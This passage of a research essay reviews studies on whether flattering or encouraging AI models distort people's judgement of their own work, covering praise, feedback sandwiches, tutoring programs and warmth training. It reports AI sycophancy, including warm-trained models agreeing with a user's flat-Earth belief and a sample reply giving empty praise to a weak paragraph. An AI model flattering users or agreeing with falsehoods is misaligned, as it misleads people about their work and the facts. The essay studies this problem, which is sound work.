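The emails improved by about 0.3 points on average, and the final marks did not differ reliably between versions. But the writers were not asked what mark they thought their emails deserved, so we can't tell from the published results whether the most flattered group finished with a higher opinion of their writing than the others.

The same researchers asked about confidence in a second study, in which 200 other people discussed policy questions with the same four versions. Average changes in confidence did not differ reliably between versions. People lost confidence in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the accurate version, 3.6% with the ordinary one and 9.7% with the most sycophantic one, so loss of confidence did not fall steadily as flattery increased. The difference between the accurate and ordinary versions was no longer quite significant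 after correction for the number of outcomes tested. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying, but its instructions changed its tone as well as its willingness to disagree, and either could have been the reason.

*Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025) compares counsellors' confidence in their skills with their actual behaviour in sessions, which Naveed and Fain did not measure. More than ninety novice counsellors practised with simulated patients, and some also received AI feedback. The least skilled overestimated themselves the most. Counsellors who received feedback did not become significantly better calibrated, and their confidence rose no more than that of counsellors who only practised. However, the study only tested the effect of receiving feedback and did not vary the amount of praise.

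A 2026 experiment by Sun and Wang separated agreement from flattery. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, people trusted a chatbot more when it agreed with them without flattering them, and their attitudes changed little. The topic was self-driving cars, so participants weren't assessing their own work.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What people judged about themselves | Outside standard |
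|---|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues | Validation and one-sided facts | Traits such as intelligence | None |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Support for the user's views, with tone held constant | How they compare with other people | None |
| Cheng and colleagues | Approval or disapproval, and tone | Whether they were in the right | Reddit verdicts, for imagined conflicts only |
| Bo and colleagues | Agreement with mistakes | Nothing directly | Quiz answers and program performance |
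| Conlon and Schwardmann | Supporting arguments, agreement and flattery together | Certainty about each answer | Correct answers, in some tasks |
| Yang and colleagues | A positive summary, and a random rating | Competence and confidence in writing | None |
| *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* | Feedback or none | Confidence in counselling skills | Scored behaviour |
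| Naveed and Fain | Agreement, praise and tone together | Nothing about their emails | Marked drafts |

The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Naveed and Fain already had four marked drafts from each person, the first and final versions of two emails. If they had also asked each writer to guess the mark for every draft, they could have tested whether flattery changed the bias of people's self-assessments and, at least roughly, their resolution.

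## Can feedback encourage first and still leave people with an accurate view?

A teacher can tell the student "you'll get there" and then give her essay on school hours 4 out of 10. The student knows that the essay is weak and that her teacher expects her to improve. If the teacher says only "you'll get there", the student has to guess the mark. Most objections to encouraging assistants apply when encouragement replaces an evaluation, so it matters whether people still take in an honest evaluation when it comes with encouragement.

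### What a compliment adds to feedback

*The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, a 1996 meta-analysis by Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi, combined the results of many studies. On average, people who received feedback on a task did 0.41 standard deviations better than people who received none, but in more than a third of cases feedback made performance worse.

In *Feedback Interventions*, a later summary of this work, Kluger and DeNisi tried to explain the variation by where feedback directs people's attention. A student thinking about her essay can use a comment to improve it. If the comment makes her think about herself, for instance whether she is clever, she has less attention left for the essay, and her feelings may get in the way. Kluger and DeNisi predicted that feedback would work less well if it drew attention to the self, and found this for both praise and destructive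 criticism.

*The Power of Feedback* (Hattie and Timperley, 2007) lists some of the figures from the meta-analysis. Each is the average gain in performance from feedback, in standard deviations.

| Feature of the feedback | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for the task | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Wording designed to discourage | −0.14 | 0.33 |
| Information about change since earlier attempts | 0.55 | 0.28 |
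| High rather than low threat to self-esteem | 0.08 | 0.47 |

The figures for praise don't show that adding a compliment makes good feedback worse. Kluger and DeNisi compared different studies, and the feedback that included praise may have contained less advice. Hattie and Timperley think praise does so little because it contains little information that helps people learn. If they are right, an opening compliment adds little but does no harm when useful advice follows.

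The figures for change since earlier attempts suggest that encouragement is more informative when it compares a student's work with her earlier work. "This draft is clearer than your last one" may please her as much as "great work", but she can check it by comparing the drafts, and a teacher can't honestly say it about every draft.

According to Hattie and Timperley, good feedback answers three questions: what the goal is, how the learner is doing, and what to do next. A self-assessment is the learner's own answer to the second. "Keep at it" answers none of them, so it can't correct a wrong self-assessment, but it also doesn't compete with a mark that could. A comment like "Strong argument" competes with the mark because both are judgments of how she is doing.

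The two researchers also distinguish feedback about the task, the process, the learner's self-regulation and the learner as a person. *The Effect of Negative Feedback on Motivation* (Fong, 2014) illustrates these levels with criticism of a student's writing. "You have not included enough detail on this topic" is about the task. A teacher could also point out that the student did not use a method from class (process) or check her work (self-regulation). "You are a bad writer" is about the person. A teacher can therefore be completely frank about an essay without judging the student who wrote it.

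These figures all measure performance, not whether people judged their own work accurately. Asking people what feedback they like doesn't show what works either. Kluger and DeNisi criticise an influential 1956 review by R. B. Ammons for treating people's fondness for feedback as evidence that it improves performance. Companies that train assistants on users' ratings risk making the same mistake.

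### Does criticism put people off without a compliment?

The usual reason for encouraging first is that criticism alone would make people give up. *A Meta-Analysis of Negative Feedback on Intrinsic Motivation* (Fong, Patall and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 78 studies of children and adults. Intrinsic motivation is the wish to do something because it is interesting or enjoyable. People who received negative feedback had less of it than people who received positive feedback, but no less than people who received neutral feedback or none.

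By this evidence, a student who hears that her essay is weak will probably be about as interested in writing as one who gets no comment, but she will be less interested than one who hears that her essay is strong. An assistant that compliments everyone may therefore motivate people somewhat, and a company that compared only praise with criticism could conclude that honesty discourages people.

Negative feedback was less discouraging when it explained how to improve, and when it judged people against a fixed criterion, as in "8 out of your 10 answers were incorrect", rather than against their classmates. Both features also make feedback more useful for self-assessment, because a student who is told what to fix has some idea of what went wrong, and she can apply a criterion she knows to her next essay. Feedback was also less discouraging when given in person, which a chatbot can't do.

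An important limitation of the studies is that the experimenters gave negative feedback regardless of performance, just as Mueller and Dweck had given praise. Some participants who had done well were told that they had done badly. Accurate criticism might be easier to accept because people can see that it is fair, or it might hurt more because they can't dismiss it.

Fong's earlier version of the analysis, which covered 79 studies, found that negative feedback also made people feel less competent than positive feedback did. If the two groups were equally able, at least one of them must have misjudged its ability on average. People evidently adjust their self-assessments to the feedback they get, even when that feedback has nothing to do with their work.

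Other researchers are more worried about bare criticism. *The Future of Feedback* (Meyer, Köller and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 50 scholars. One study presented there found that negative feedback lowered students' confidence and made them feel threatened, and that they did not use it. The participants considered the evidence on praise mixed. Praise can increase motivation when it recognises effort, strategy or progress, but can reduce engagement when it implies that the learner has already reached the goal. A student who reads "This is a strong argument" may reasonably stop there, even if the next sentence suggests adding a counterargument.

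### Compliments around criticism

Many managers and teachers learn to give a "feedback sandwich", which puts criticism between two positive remarks. Parkes, Abercrombie and McCarty stated their main result in the title of a 2013 article, *Feedback sandwiches affect perceptions but not performance*. Prochazka and colleagues reported more favourable results for the method in 2020. In 2009, Lipnevich and Smith compared several kinds of feedback on college students' essays and found that detailed comments worked best without a grade or praise.

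A feedback sandwich, which puts criticism between two compliments, doesn't have to mislead anyone. If a teacher always uses one, students can learn to ignore the compliments and read the criticism. They can still tell which of their essays was best if the criticism depends on the quality of the work. But a new student doesn't know the teacher's habits, and may average the compliments and the criticism and conclude that the essay was "pretty good".

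Something like this may have happened in Yang and colleagues' experiment on cover letters. The positive summary was supposed to restate GPT-4's harsh criticism, but it could also make the verdict more favorable. For example, one letter was criticized as excessively informal and weakly linked to the job, but described in the summary as "a promising foundation". Writers rated how positive the feedback was from 1 to 7. Those who received a summary gave an average of 4.74, which is slightly positive, and the others gave 3.92.

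The writers then revised their letters and rated the result. Two raters who did not know the study's purpose also scored each revised letter from 4 to 20.

| | With the summary | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Writers' ratings of their own effort and the letter's quality (1 to 7) | 5.62 | 5.15 |
| Raters' scores for the revised letter (4 to 20) | about 13.3 | about 13.1 |

The raters' scores did not differ reliably, but the writers with a summary thought more highly of their work. This is some of the most direct evidence that kind words can raise self-assessment even when all the criticism remains.

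The experiment doesn't show which group rated itself more accurately, because the harsh criticism may have made writers without the summary rate themselves too low. The self-ratings also combined effort, quality and confidence that the letter met its goals, so people may have felt they tried harder without thinking the letter was much better. The summary always came last, so the experiment can't show whether an opening compliment would have had the same effect.

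Confidence in a skill can change separately from judgements of a particular piece of work. The summary raised writers' ratings of their revisions but did not protect their general confidence in writing. Ernst, Prinz-Weiß and colleagues (2025), who later published a *Correction* to the methods section, found the opposite pattern among future mathematics teachers. Feedback that did not match the student teachers' performance affected their belief in their abilities but not the accuracy of their self-assessments. A researcher who measures only one of these could miss an effect on the other.

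### High standards and a stated belief in the student

"Wise feedback" encourages students without complimenting their work. The teacher criticises the work, explains that the criticism reflects high standards, and says that the student can meet them. The psychologists Geoffrey Cohen, Claude Steele and Lee Ross developed the idea in a 1999 paper about white teachers and Black students. A Black student who receives criticism from a white teacher has to consider whether it reflects the quality of the work or the teacher's prejudice. In the paper's experiments, Black students who received only criticism rated the critic as more biased and felt less motivated than white students did. When the critic added the statements about high standards and the student's ability to meet them, Black students responded as positively as white students.

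David Yeager and colleagues, including Cohen, tested wise feedback in American classrooms in 2014. Teachers wrote critical comments on seventh graders' essays, and the researchers attached a note to each essay. Some notes said that the teacher had very high expectations and knew the student could reach them. The others said only that the comments were feedback. Among Black students, about 70% of those who got the high-expectations note handed in a revised essay, compared with 17% of those who got the other note. The difference among white students was smaller. In a second experiment, in which the whole class revised, wise feedback improved the final drafts. Each experiment had only a few dozen students, so the true effect could be much smaller.

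Kluger and DeNisi's theory might lead us to expect the note to backfire, because it is partly about the student. The note may avoid this because students who suspect prejudice are already thinking about themselves, and it lets them go back to thinking about the essay.

The note also doesn't change the evaluation, so it gives a student no reason to think her essay is better than the comments indicate. Its mention of high standards helps explain why there are so many comments. But "I know you can reach them" is a prediction about the student that could be wrong. Neither study tested whether students who read the note became better at judging their own writing or only more willing to work on it.

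### Tutoring programs

Sidney D'Mello, Arthur Graesser and colleagues compared two versions of AutoTutor, a program that teaches subjects such as computer literacy through conversation. The supportive version tried to detect when students were bored, confused or frustrated, and responded with empathy and encouragement. In the second session of a 2010 study, students who knew little about the subject learned more from the supportive version than from the ordinary one. Students who already knew more did not benefit. The right amount of encouragement may depend on the learner, and an assistant that supports everyone equally may waste some people's time.

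Tests of AutoTutor mainly measured how much people learned. A group in Bochum, Germany, measured both learning and calibration, using mathematics exercises with what it calls guiding feedback. The program confirms correct answers. If it recognises a common mistake, it explains the mistake without giving the solution. If it can't identify the mistake, it tells the student that the answer is incorrect and offers to take her through the problem in smaller steps.

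Suppose a student miscalculates the probability that a certain share of ticket holders will turn up for a flight, and the program can't identify her mistake. It takes her through the steps, and at the second one she uses the wrong formula for the variance. She now knows that she chose the right distribution but got the variance wrong, which gives her a more precise view of her ability than "wrong" or "nearly there" would.

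*Optimizing guiding feedback through pedagogical agents and generative artificial intelligence* (Razeghpour, Kallweit and Rolka, 2026) describes an experiment in which 64 students received either guiding or summarising feedback. With summarising feedback, the program explained how to solve the problem whenever it couldn't identify the mistake. Guiding feedback led to greater gains in performance, confidence and calibration. A student who is given an explanation can think she could have solved the problem herself, whereas working through the steps shows her whether she can. The experiment varied how detailed and active the feedback was, but not how encouraging it was.

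In *Effects of guiding feedback on students' performance, calibration, and self-efficacy*, Razeghpour and Rolka (2026) studied 196 engineering students on a statistics course. Before each of five assignments, students could do a practice task with guiding feedback. They rated their confidence from 1 to 8, and the researchers converted assignment scores to the same scale to calculate bias.

| Practice tasks completed | Students | Confidence (1 to 8) | Score (0 to 1) | Bias (−7 to 7) |
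|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 31 | 4.67 | 0.28 | +1.92 |
| 2–3 | 33 | 4.84 | 0.34 | +1.44 |
| 4–5 | 132 | 5.21 | 0.61 | −0.21 |

The three groups were about equally confident, and the small differences could easily be due to chance. But the students who practised most scored about twice as high as the others, so their confidence was justified. If the practice was responsible, it corrected their overconfidence by making them better at statistics, without making them think less of themselves. An honest tutor can therefore sometimes help people assess themselves accurately without discouraging them.

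However, students chose how much to practise. Those who did every task may have been better at mathematics from the start, and overconfident students may have skipped practice because they thought they didn't need it. Students with high scores also have less room on the scale to overestimate themselves. The experiment with 64 students is better evidence that the feedback itself helped.

Razeghpour, Kallweit and Rolka have since proposed adding a cartoon tutor that looks cheerful when an answer is correct and thoughtful when it is wrong. They cite research in which tutors who smiled too often became less credible and less motivating. They have not yet tested their design, but unlike unconditional praise, a smile that appears only after correct answers would be informative as well as friendly.

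Researchers have also begun to test language models in this way. In *Self-assessment accuracy in the age of artificial intelligence*, 459 upper secondary students wrote an argumentative essay in English as a foreign language and rated it. They then revised it, with or without comments from GPT-3.5, and rated it again. The same design would suit an experiment on encouragement.

### Does training a model to be warm make it less accurate?

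A teacher can be kind and still mark an essay honestly, but a language model may not be able to separate the two, because training that changes its tone may also change the content of its answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this on five models, including GPT-4o, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style without changing their meaning. They then trained each model on the rewritten replies and asked it questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

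The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user said they were sad, and to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. In one example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model politely corrects them, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees. A warm model may therefore be least likely to correct a discouraged student who is wrong about her own work.

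The training hardly changed the models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model scored lower on general knowledge. As a control, the researchers trained three of the larger models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models made about as many mistakes as the originals or fewer, which suggests that the warmth, not the extra training, caused the extra mistakes. Instructing models to be warm, without retraining them, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

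In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, and in one version they kept the original replies. That version also made the models less reliable, often by as much as the warm version did. One model's score on a truthfulness test fell by 9 points with either version, while its score on school mathematics fell by 14 points with the original replies but rose by 2 with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem was a mismatch between long, casual conversations and short factual questions.

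The two results are compatible if small models lose accuracy after almost any extra training and larger ones lose it mainly after training for warmth. Shi and colleagues trained only models with about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while Ibrahim and colleagues used larger ones for their cold control. The cold replies may also have differed from the warm ones in other ways, such as length. For now, training for warmth seems to be a real but avoidable risk to accuracy.

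Shi and colleagues also found that selective warmth helps. When they told GPT-4o-mini to be warm about everything, its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 73% to 62%. When they told it to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts, it did better on those questions than with any of the seven other prompts they tried. An assistant giving feedback on an essay could likewise be kind about the student's frustration and direct about her argument.

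But changing the tone did not stop the models from agreeing with people. Even with the best prompt, GPT-4o-mini gave the sycophantic answer 89% of the time on a test designed to elicit such answers. Newer models may do better, but a company can't assume that removing an assistant's warmth will make it honest. Neither team tested feedback on users' own work.

### Two kind replies to a weak paragraph

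Suppose the student shows an assistant this paragraph from her essay:

> Our school should start an hour later. Teenagers need at least eight hours of sleep, and most of us don't get it. If school started later, everyone would be happier and learn more. Eight o'clock is too early for teenagers. That is why our school should definitely start at nine.

The assistant might reply:

> You looked for a fact to support your claim, which is a great way to start! Your paragraph is clear and persuasive, and you obviously care a lot about this. Another example could make it even stronger. You'll get there!

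Or it might reply:

> You looked for a fact to support your claim and found a relevant one. The argument is still weak, and I'd give it about 4 out of 10 for your year. Three of your five sentences say the same thing, and you haven't shown that students would sleep more if school started later. They might just go to bed later. You also don't have an answer for parents who have to be at work by eight. If you cut the repetition and deal with those two problems, which you can do in an afternoon, it could be a 6 or 7.

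Both replies begin with the same process praise and end with encouragement. The first also contains advice, and most of the reply is pleasant and hard to dispute. But the assistant could send it almost unchanged to a student who had written an excellent paragraph, so this student can't tell from it whether hers is excellent.

Parts of the second reply would be obviously false if the assistant sent it to the other student. The reply gives a mark and the comparison it is based on, and the student can check the mark herself by counting the repeated sentences and looking for the missing parents. If she checks her next paragraph the same way before showing it to anyone, she may not need to ask how good it is.

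## How does a learner with a teacher differ from a user with an assistant?

A teacher or an assistant might tell the student that her essay on school hours makes a strong argument. Most experiments on praise resemble the exchange with the teacher. An adult praised a child for something the child had just done alone, and often arranged for the child to fail a few minutes later. Someone using an assistant may be an adult, may have written only half of the text, and may never find out that the text was poor.

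### Compliments without a motive

People who receive a compliment often wonder about the reason for it. A salesman who admires a customer's taste may want a commission. In five studies of shoppers, Chai, Li and Huang (2026), in *Machine talk*, found that people were more receptive to flattery from a service robot than from a person, but preferred praise from a person. The shoppers thought people flattered out of self-interest and praised out of kindness, and they saw no motive behind the robot's flattery or praise.

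If this applies to assistants, users will be less suspicious of an empty compliment from an assistant than from a colleague, and less pleased by a deserved one. It may not apply, because shoppers can enjoy flattery without believing it, and they haven't made anything for a robot to judge. Users may also draw the wrong conclusion from an assistant's apparent lack of motive, since it earns no commission but the company behind it wants people to come back.

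Giving the robot a human appearance didn't change what people thought of its motives. When the researchers drew attention to its thought processes, people attributed more of a motive to it and preferred praise to flattery more strongly. Some assistants show users a version of their reasoning before replying, which might make people warier of their compliments too.

Older studies disagree about whether people dismiss praise from a computer. Mishra's participants took it at face value, but American college students reacted differently. Lipnevich and Smith gave them comments on an essay for *Response to Assessment Feedback* (2008). Some of the 464 students believed the comments came from their instructor, and others believed they came from a computer. In later interviews with 49 of them for *I really need feedback to learn* (2009), those who thought a computer had praised them called the praise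 generic or meaningless and assumed that everyone in the class had received it. One student who thought the professor had praised her noticed that he had used her first name, and concluded that he really knew her and liked her work.

Only eight of the students interviewed had received praise they attributed to a computer. That praise was a single general statement, and they were right to discount it. An assistant can now mention a detail from a student's essay, such as her figure about teenage sleep, so the praise seems to apply only to that essay. She may not realise that the assistant would have found something equally nice to say about any other essay.

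### Fear of being judged

People also seem to worry less about being judged by a machine than by a person. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six studies with 3,341 people. In one, 600 people imagined arriving late for work at a university bookshop, listened to a rude supervisor, and described the experience to a coworker or an AI system. They all then heard the same recorded message of support. Fear of negative evaluation averaged 3.00 on a scale from 1 to 5 among those who thought the message came from AI, and 3.45 among those who thought it came from a coworker.

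A second study, with 1,099 people, added a stranger from a support hotline. The stranger caused about as much fear (3.12) as the coworker (3.21), and the AI caused less (2.80), so the fear doesn't depend on knowing the other person. The researchers attribute the AI's lower score to what people expect of AI, since people in a pilot study considered humans much more likely than AI to judge someone negatively.

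These participants wanted comfort after a bad morning, not an opinion of their work. But one student Lipnevich and Smith interviewed had received a low mark and was relieved that the professor hadn't read such a bad essay.

*Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, 2026) looked for similar reactions to tutoring. Each of 27 computer science students had two text-chat sessions in which they explained what pieces of code did. The researchers told them that one tutor was human and the other was AI, but the same person wrote all the replies. Five students felt more pressure or anxiety with the tutor they thought was human, though for some this was a reason to try harder. Eleven doubted that an AI could offer real care or connection, and some found its praise artificial. Others found it encouraging, including a student who had started with little confidence and said the compliments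 made success seem possible.

The students felt equally competent with both tutors. They rated their relationship with the "human" higher (median 19 out of 24, versus 16), but the difference wasn't significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The researchers didn't check whether students believed the labels, and several students said the supposed human seemed like an AI.

Three students found it discouraging when the tutor offered to reveal an answer, because they took the offer as a lack of confidence in them. Two of the three were talking about the supposed AI. Adults in Meyer's research drew a similar conclusion from a teacher's praise, so people may sometimes wonder what a machine expects of them.

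*Same Feedback, Different Source* (Morris and Maes, 2026) found that people who believed a human teaching assistant had written their feedback did not expect to be judged more than people who knew it came from AI. In the study, 148 people took a programming tutorial with feedback from Claude Sonnet 4, and about a third were told that a teaching assistant had written it. Those who believed this spent 28% longer on the task than people who waited equally long for feedback labelled as AI, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction. The comparison also left out the 23 of 50 people who didn't believe a teaching assistant had written their feedback, which weakens the random assignment. Those 23 people wrote simpler programs than people who knew their feedback came from AI.

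If users do fear an assistant less than a teacher, there is less reason for it to encourage them before evaluating their work. Teachers soften criticism partly because students feel humiliated when criticized by someone whose opinion matters to them. A student who would be embarrassed to show her teacher a weak draft can show it to an assistant, and may be able to accept a blunt assessment.

### Praise for work the assistant did

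In the classic experiments, children solved the puzzles themselves, so praise for the result was praise for their own work. An assistant may outline a user's essay, rewrite half the sentences and then praise the finished text, which is only partly the user's work.

Suppose a student's draft deserves 4 out of 10, and the assistant turns it into an essay that deserves 8. The assistant can now accurately tell her, "This is a strong argument." But if she takes that praise as evidence of how well she writes, it will mislead her as much as if it had been about her own draft. This is a particular risk with outcome praise, the most common kind from assistants, because it leaves out who produced the result.

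A writer's text can improve without the writer learning any more. *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (2024) reports an experiment in which learners who used ChatGPT improved their essay scores more than three other groups did, but didn't gain more knowledge or do better at applying it elsewhere.

However, people don't take all the credit for work they do with AI. IE University's *The student brain in the age of generative AI* cites a 2025 study by Kosmyna and colleagues in which students who relied heavily on a language model felt less ownership of their essays than students who wrote without one. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), AI advice made people more confident about the event they were planning but had little effect on their general confidence. The advice also increased their confidence in the AI, which suggests they gave it part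 of the credit. A user who gives an assistant part of the credit for an essay it praises may conclude that the essay is good, but not that she is a good writer.

### Overconfidence without any praise

People who work with an assistant often overestimate how well they have done, and the best-known experiment suggests that much of this error would occur even without flattery. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people twenty logic problems from the American law school admission test. ChatGPT was open beside each problem, and people had to consult it at least once before answering. They scored more than three points higher than an earlier sample of 3,543 people who had worked without AI, but they overestimated their own scores by about the same number of points. A statistical model estimated their bias at about twice that of the earlier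 sample.

The earlier sample had worked under different conditions, so the researchers ran a second study with its own control group. They told everyone they could earn extra money by estimating their score accurately, and analysed data from 452 people.

| Group | Average score (out of 20) | Average estimate | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with ChatGPT | 12.98 | 16.50 | +3.52 |
| Second study, with ChatGPT | 13.31 | 17.13 | +3.82 |
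| Second study, without AI | 9.71 | 13.62 | +3.91 |

In the second study, ChatGPT improved people's test scores, but people overestimated their scores by almost four points with or without it. Their resolution was also about the same. If we pick one right and one wrong answer from the same person, the right one has the higher confidence rating about 62% of the time with ChatGPT and 61% without it, where 50% is chance. The title of a WBUR column, *AI makes us overestimate our knowledge and performance*, therefore overstates what the research found.

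The first study also asked people how many problems they could solve without AI. Their average estimate was 11.64 before the test and 11.61 after it, so working on twenty problems with ChatGPT's help hardly changed their opinion of their own ability. That opinion was probably too high, since the earlier sample had scored only 9.45.

Help from AI might still make people overconfident in other tasks. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, argues that people judge themselves partly by the finished product, which AI can improve much faster than it improves their understanding. He cites an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In another, by Li and colleagues, people became more confident in their own judgement when the AI expressed more confidence, and the effect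 lasted after they stopped using the AI.

Koch also describes a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with 994 students. Those who practised with a standard GPT-4 tutor did 48% better than the control group during practice, but 17% worse once they had to work without it. A second tutor with safeguards for learning largely prevented this loss. A student who judged her ability by her practice scores with the standard tutor would have overestimated it, even if the tutor had never praised her.

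Comparing users of a flattering assistant with people who work alone would mix the effect of praise with the effect of help. To use invented figures, suppose people overestimate their essay marks by 1 point when they write alone, by 2 points with help from a plain-spoken assistant, and by 2.5 points with equally good help from a flattering one. Praise accounts for only half a point of that last overestimate. To measure its effect, researchers have to compare two assistants that give the same help in a different tone.

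### After the compliment

In most of Mueller and Dweck's experiments, the harm from praising intelligence appeared only after the children had failed at harder puzzles. A user may never face such a clear failure. Someone whose cover letter an assistant praised may not hear back from the employer, and may blame the job market. When a program crashes, the assistant may fix it before the user has thought about why it failed. Without a clear failure, person praise is less likely to make users give up, but nothing corrects their opinion of their own ability if it is too high.

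When a user fails, an assistant can explain why, but the most motivating explanation isn't necessarily the true one. Peter, McArthur and Stasz (1988), in *Motivational consequences of computer- and teacher-generated attribution feedback*, had a computer or a human tutor tell students they had failed because of bad luck or low effort. Both explanations made students persist far more than no feedback did, and blaming bad luck had the larger effect. An assistant that tells a rejected applicant "you were just unlucky" may therefore persuade her to apply again while hiding the weakness in her letter.

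Marks and exams regularly show pupils how good their work is. In the WBUR column, Joelle Renstrom says her students at Boston University assess their own performance on each essay, and that their assessment should roughly match the grade. A student whose assistant has called every essay strong would soon notice if the grades were lower. Outside school, a programmer can check code within seconds by running it, a novelist may wait months for a publisher's reply, and people who write poems for themselves may never get a second opinion. Assistants also gave excessive praise much more often in moral reasoning than in chemistry, so users may get the most unearned praise where they have the fewest ways to check it.

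### More compliments from less familiar sources

Most praise experiments involve a few sentences of praise on one day. According to the WBUR column, ChatGPT handles more than 2 billion queries a day from 800 million weekly users, or about seventeen queries per user per week. Only some replies contain praise, but a regular user could receive hundreds of compliments in a year.

With that much experience, people could learn how freely an assistant gives praise and start to discount it. But experience doesn't always correct a mistaken belief about AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) randomly assigned people to do tasks with AI or alone. Those who used AI became worse at estimating how much time it saved, and went on to use it more. A user can time a task with a clock, but has no comparably simple way to find out how often an assistant praises weak essays.

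A teacher usually knows a pupil's earlier work, so she can comment on progress and may notice when an essay doesn't sound like the pupil. An assistant that sees only one essay has to judge it against a general standard or rely on what the user says about herself. Some assistants now remember earlier conversations. Memory could make their praise more informative if they used it to track a student's progress, or more flattering if they used it to learn what she likes to hear.

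### Older users with more control

Many people who use assistants are adults, and findings about children may not apply to them. An older Education Northwest review of research on schools found that unconditional praise was mostly unrelated to achievement, although younger children and pupils of low ability did get some academic benefit from it. The case for unconditional praise is therefore strongest for pupils at the start of school, and weaker for adults who want to know whether a business plan will work.

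Adults are also more likely than young children to ask what a compliment implies about them, so praise would be less likely to raise their self-assessments. But if people take a computer's praise at face value, being an adult may protect users less with an assistant than with a teacher.

Users can also change the feedback they get. A pupil has to accept her teacher's marking, while a user can ask an assistant to be strict, give a mark, or list the three worst faults in an essay. This advantage mostly helps people who already suspect their work might be weak, because someone who believes the first compliment has no reason to ask for criticism. Users can also rephrase the request or try other assistants until they get approval, while a pupil can't keep handing in the same essay until the teacher likes it.

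The table sets out these differences and their likely effect on self-assessment. Some of the effects are inferences from studies of other questions.

| Condition | Learner with a teacher | User with an assistant | Likely effect on errors in self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive for praise | The learner may suspect one | People see little or none | More errors if users drop their guard; fewer if they assume everyone gets the same praise |
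| Fear of judgement | Common | Lower in most studies | Fewer, because users can show weak work and hear plain criticism |
| Authorship | Mostly the learner's own work | Often shared with the assistant | More, because even accurate praise may credit the wrong author |
| Age | Mostly children in the experiments | Often adults | Unclear |
| Failure after praise | Within minutes in the experiments | Late, hidden or absent | More, because nothing corrects a high opinion, though praise may do less harm to persistence |
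| Outside checks | Regular marks and exams | Immediate for code, rare for much writing | More where checks are rare |
| Number of compliments | A few in the experiments | Possibly hundreds a year | Unclear; users may learn to discount praise or may not |
| Knowledge of past work | Usually good | Often none | More, because praise can't show progress |
| Power to ask for criticism | Limited | Available at any time | Fewer for people who ask; more for people who keep looking for approval |

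### Children with AI tutors

The two settings are nearly the same when a child learns from an AI tutor. Vu and colleagues mention Alpha School, where AI-driven platforms deliver the academic lessons and human supervisors help pupils use them. Its pupils are about the same age as the children in the praise experiments. If the tutor gives hints and lets a pupil find the answers, any praise is for her own work. She will also get questions wrong during a lesson, so failure can follow praise as quickly as it did in Mueller and Dweck's experiments. The platform can keep a record of her earlier answers, which serves as something like a teacher's knowledge of her progress.

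The findings on the type of praise should therefore apply better to this pupil than to an adult with a business plan. Her tutor should probably avoid telling her she is clever, for the same modest reasons that a teacher should. She also has less control than an adult user, because the school chooses the tutor and its instructions, and she may not know she could ask it to be stricter.

The main remaining difference is that her praise comes from a machine. A five-year-old may not assume the same things about a machine's motives as the adults in the research on robots and AI support. Young children can tell a selective praiser from an indiscriminate one when they can compare the two, but a child alone with a tutor hears only its comments on her own work. Researchers could test how much the source of the praise matters by repeating Kamins and Dweck's experiment with a tutor on a tablet in place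 of the experimenter who played the teacher.

A school that uses such a tutor could also run the missing experiment on praise and self-assessment during real lessons. It would randomly vary how much the tutor praises pupils and ask them to predict their score before each quiz.
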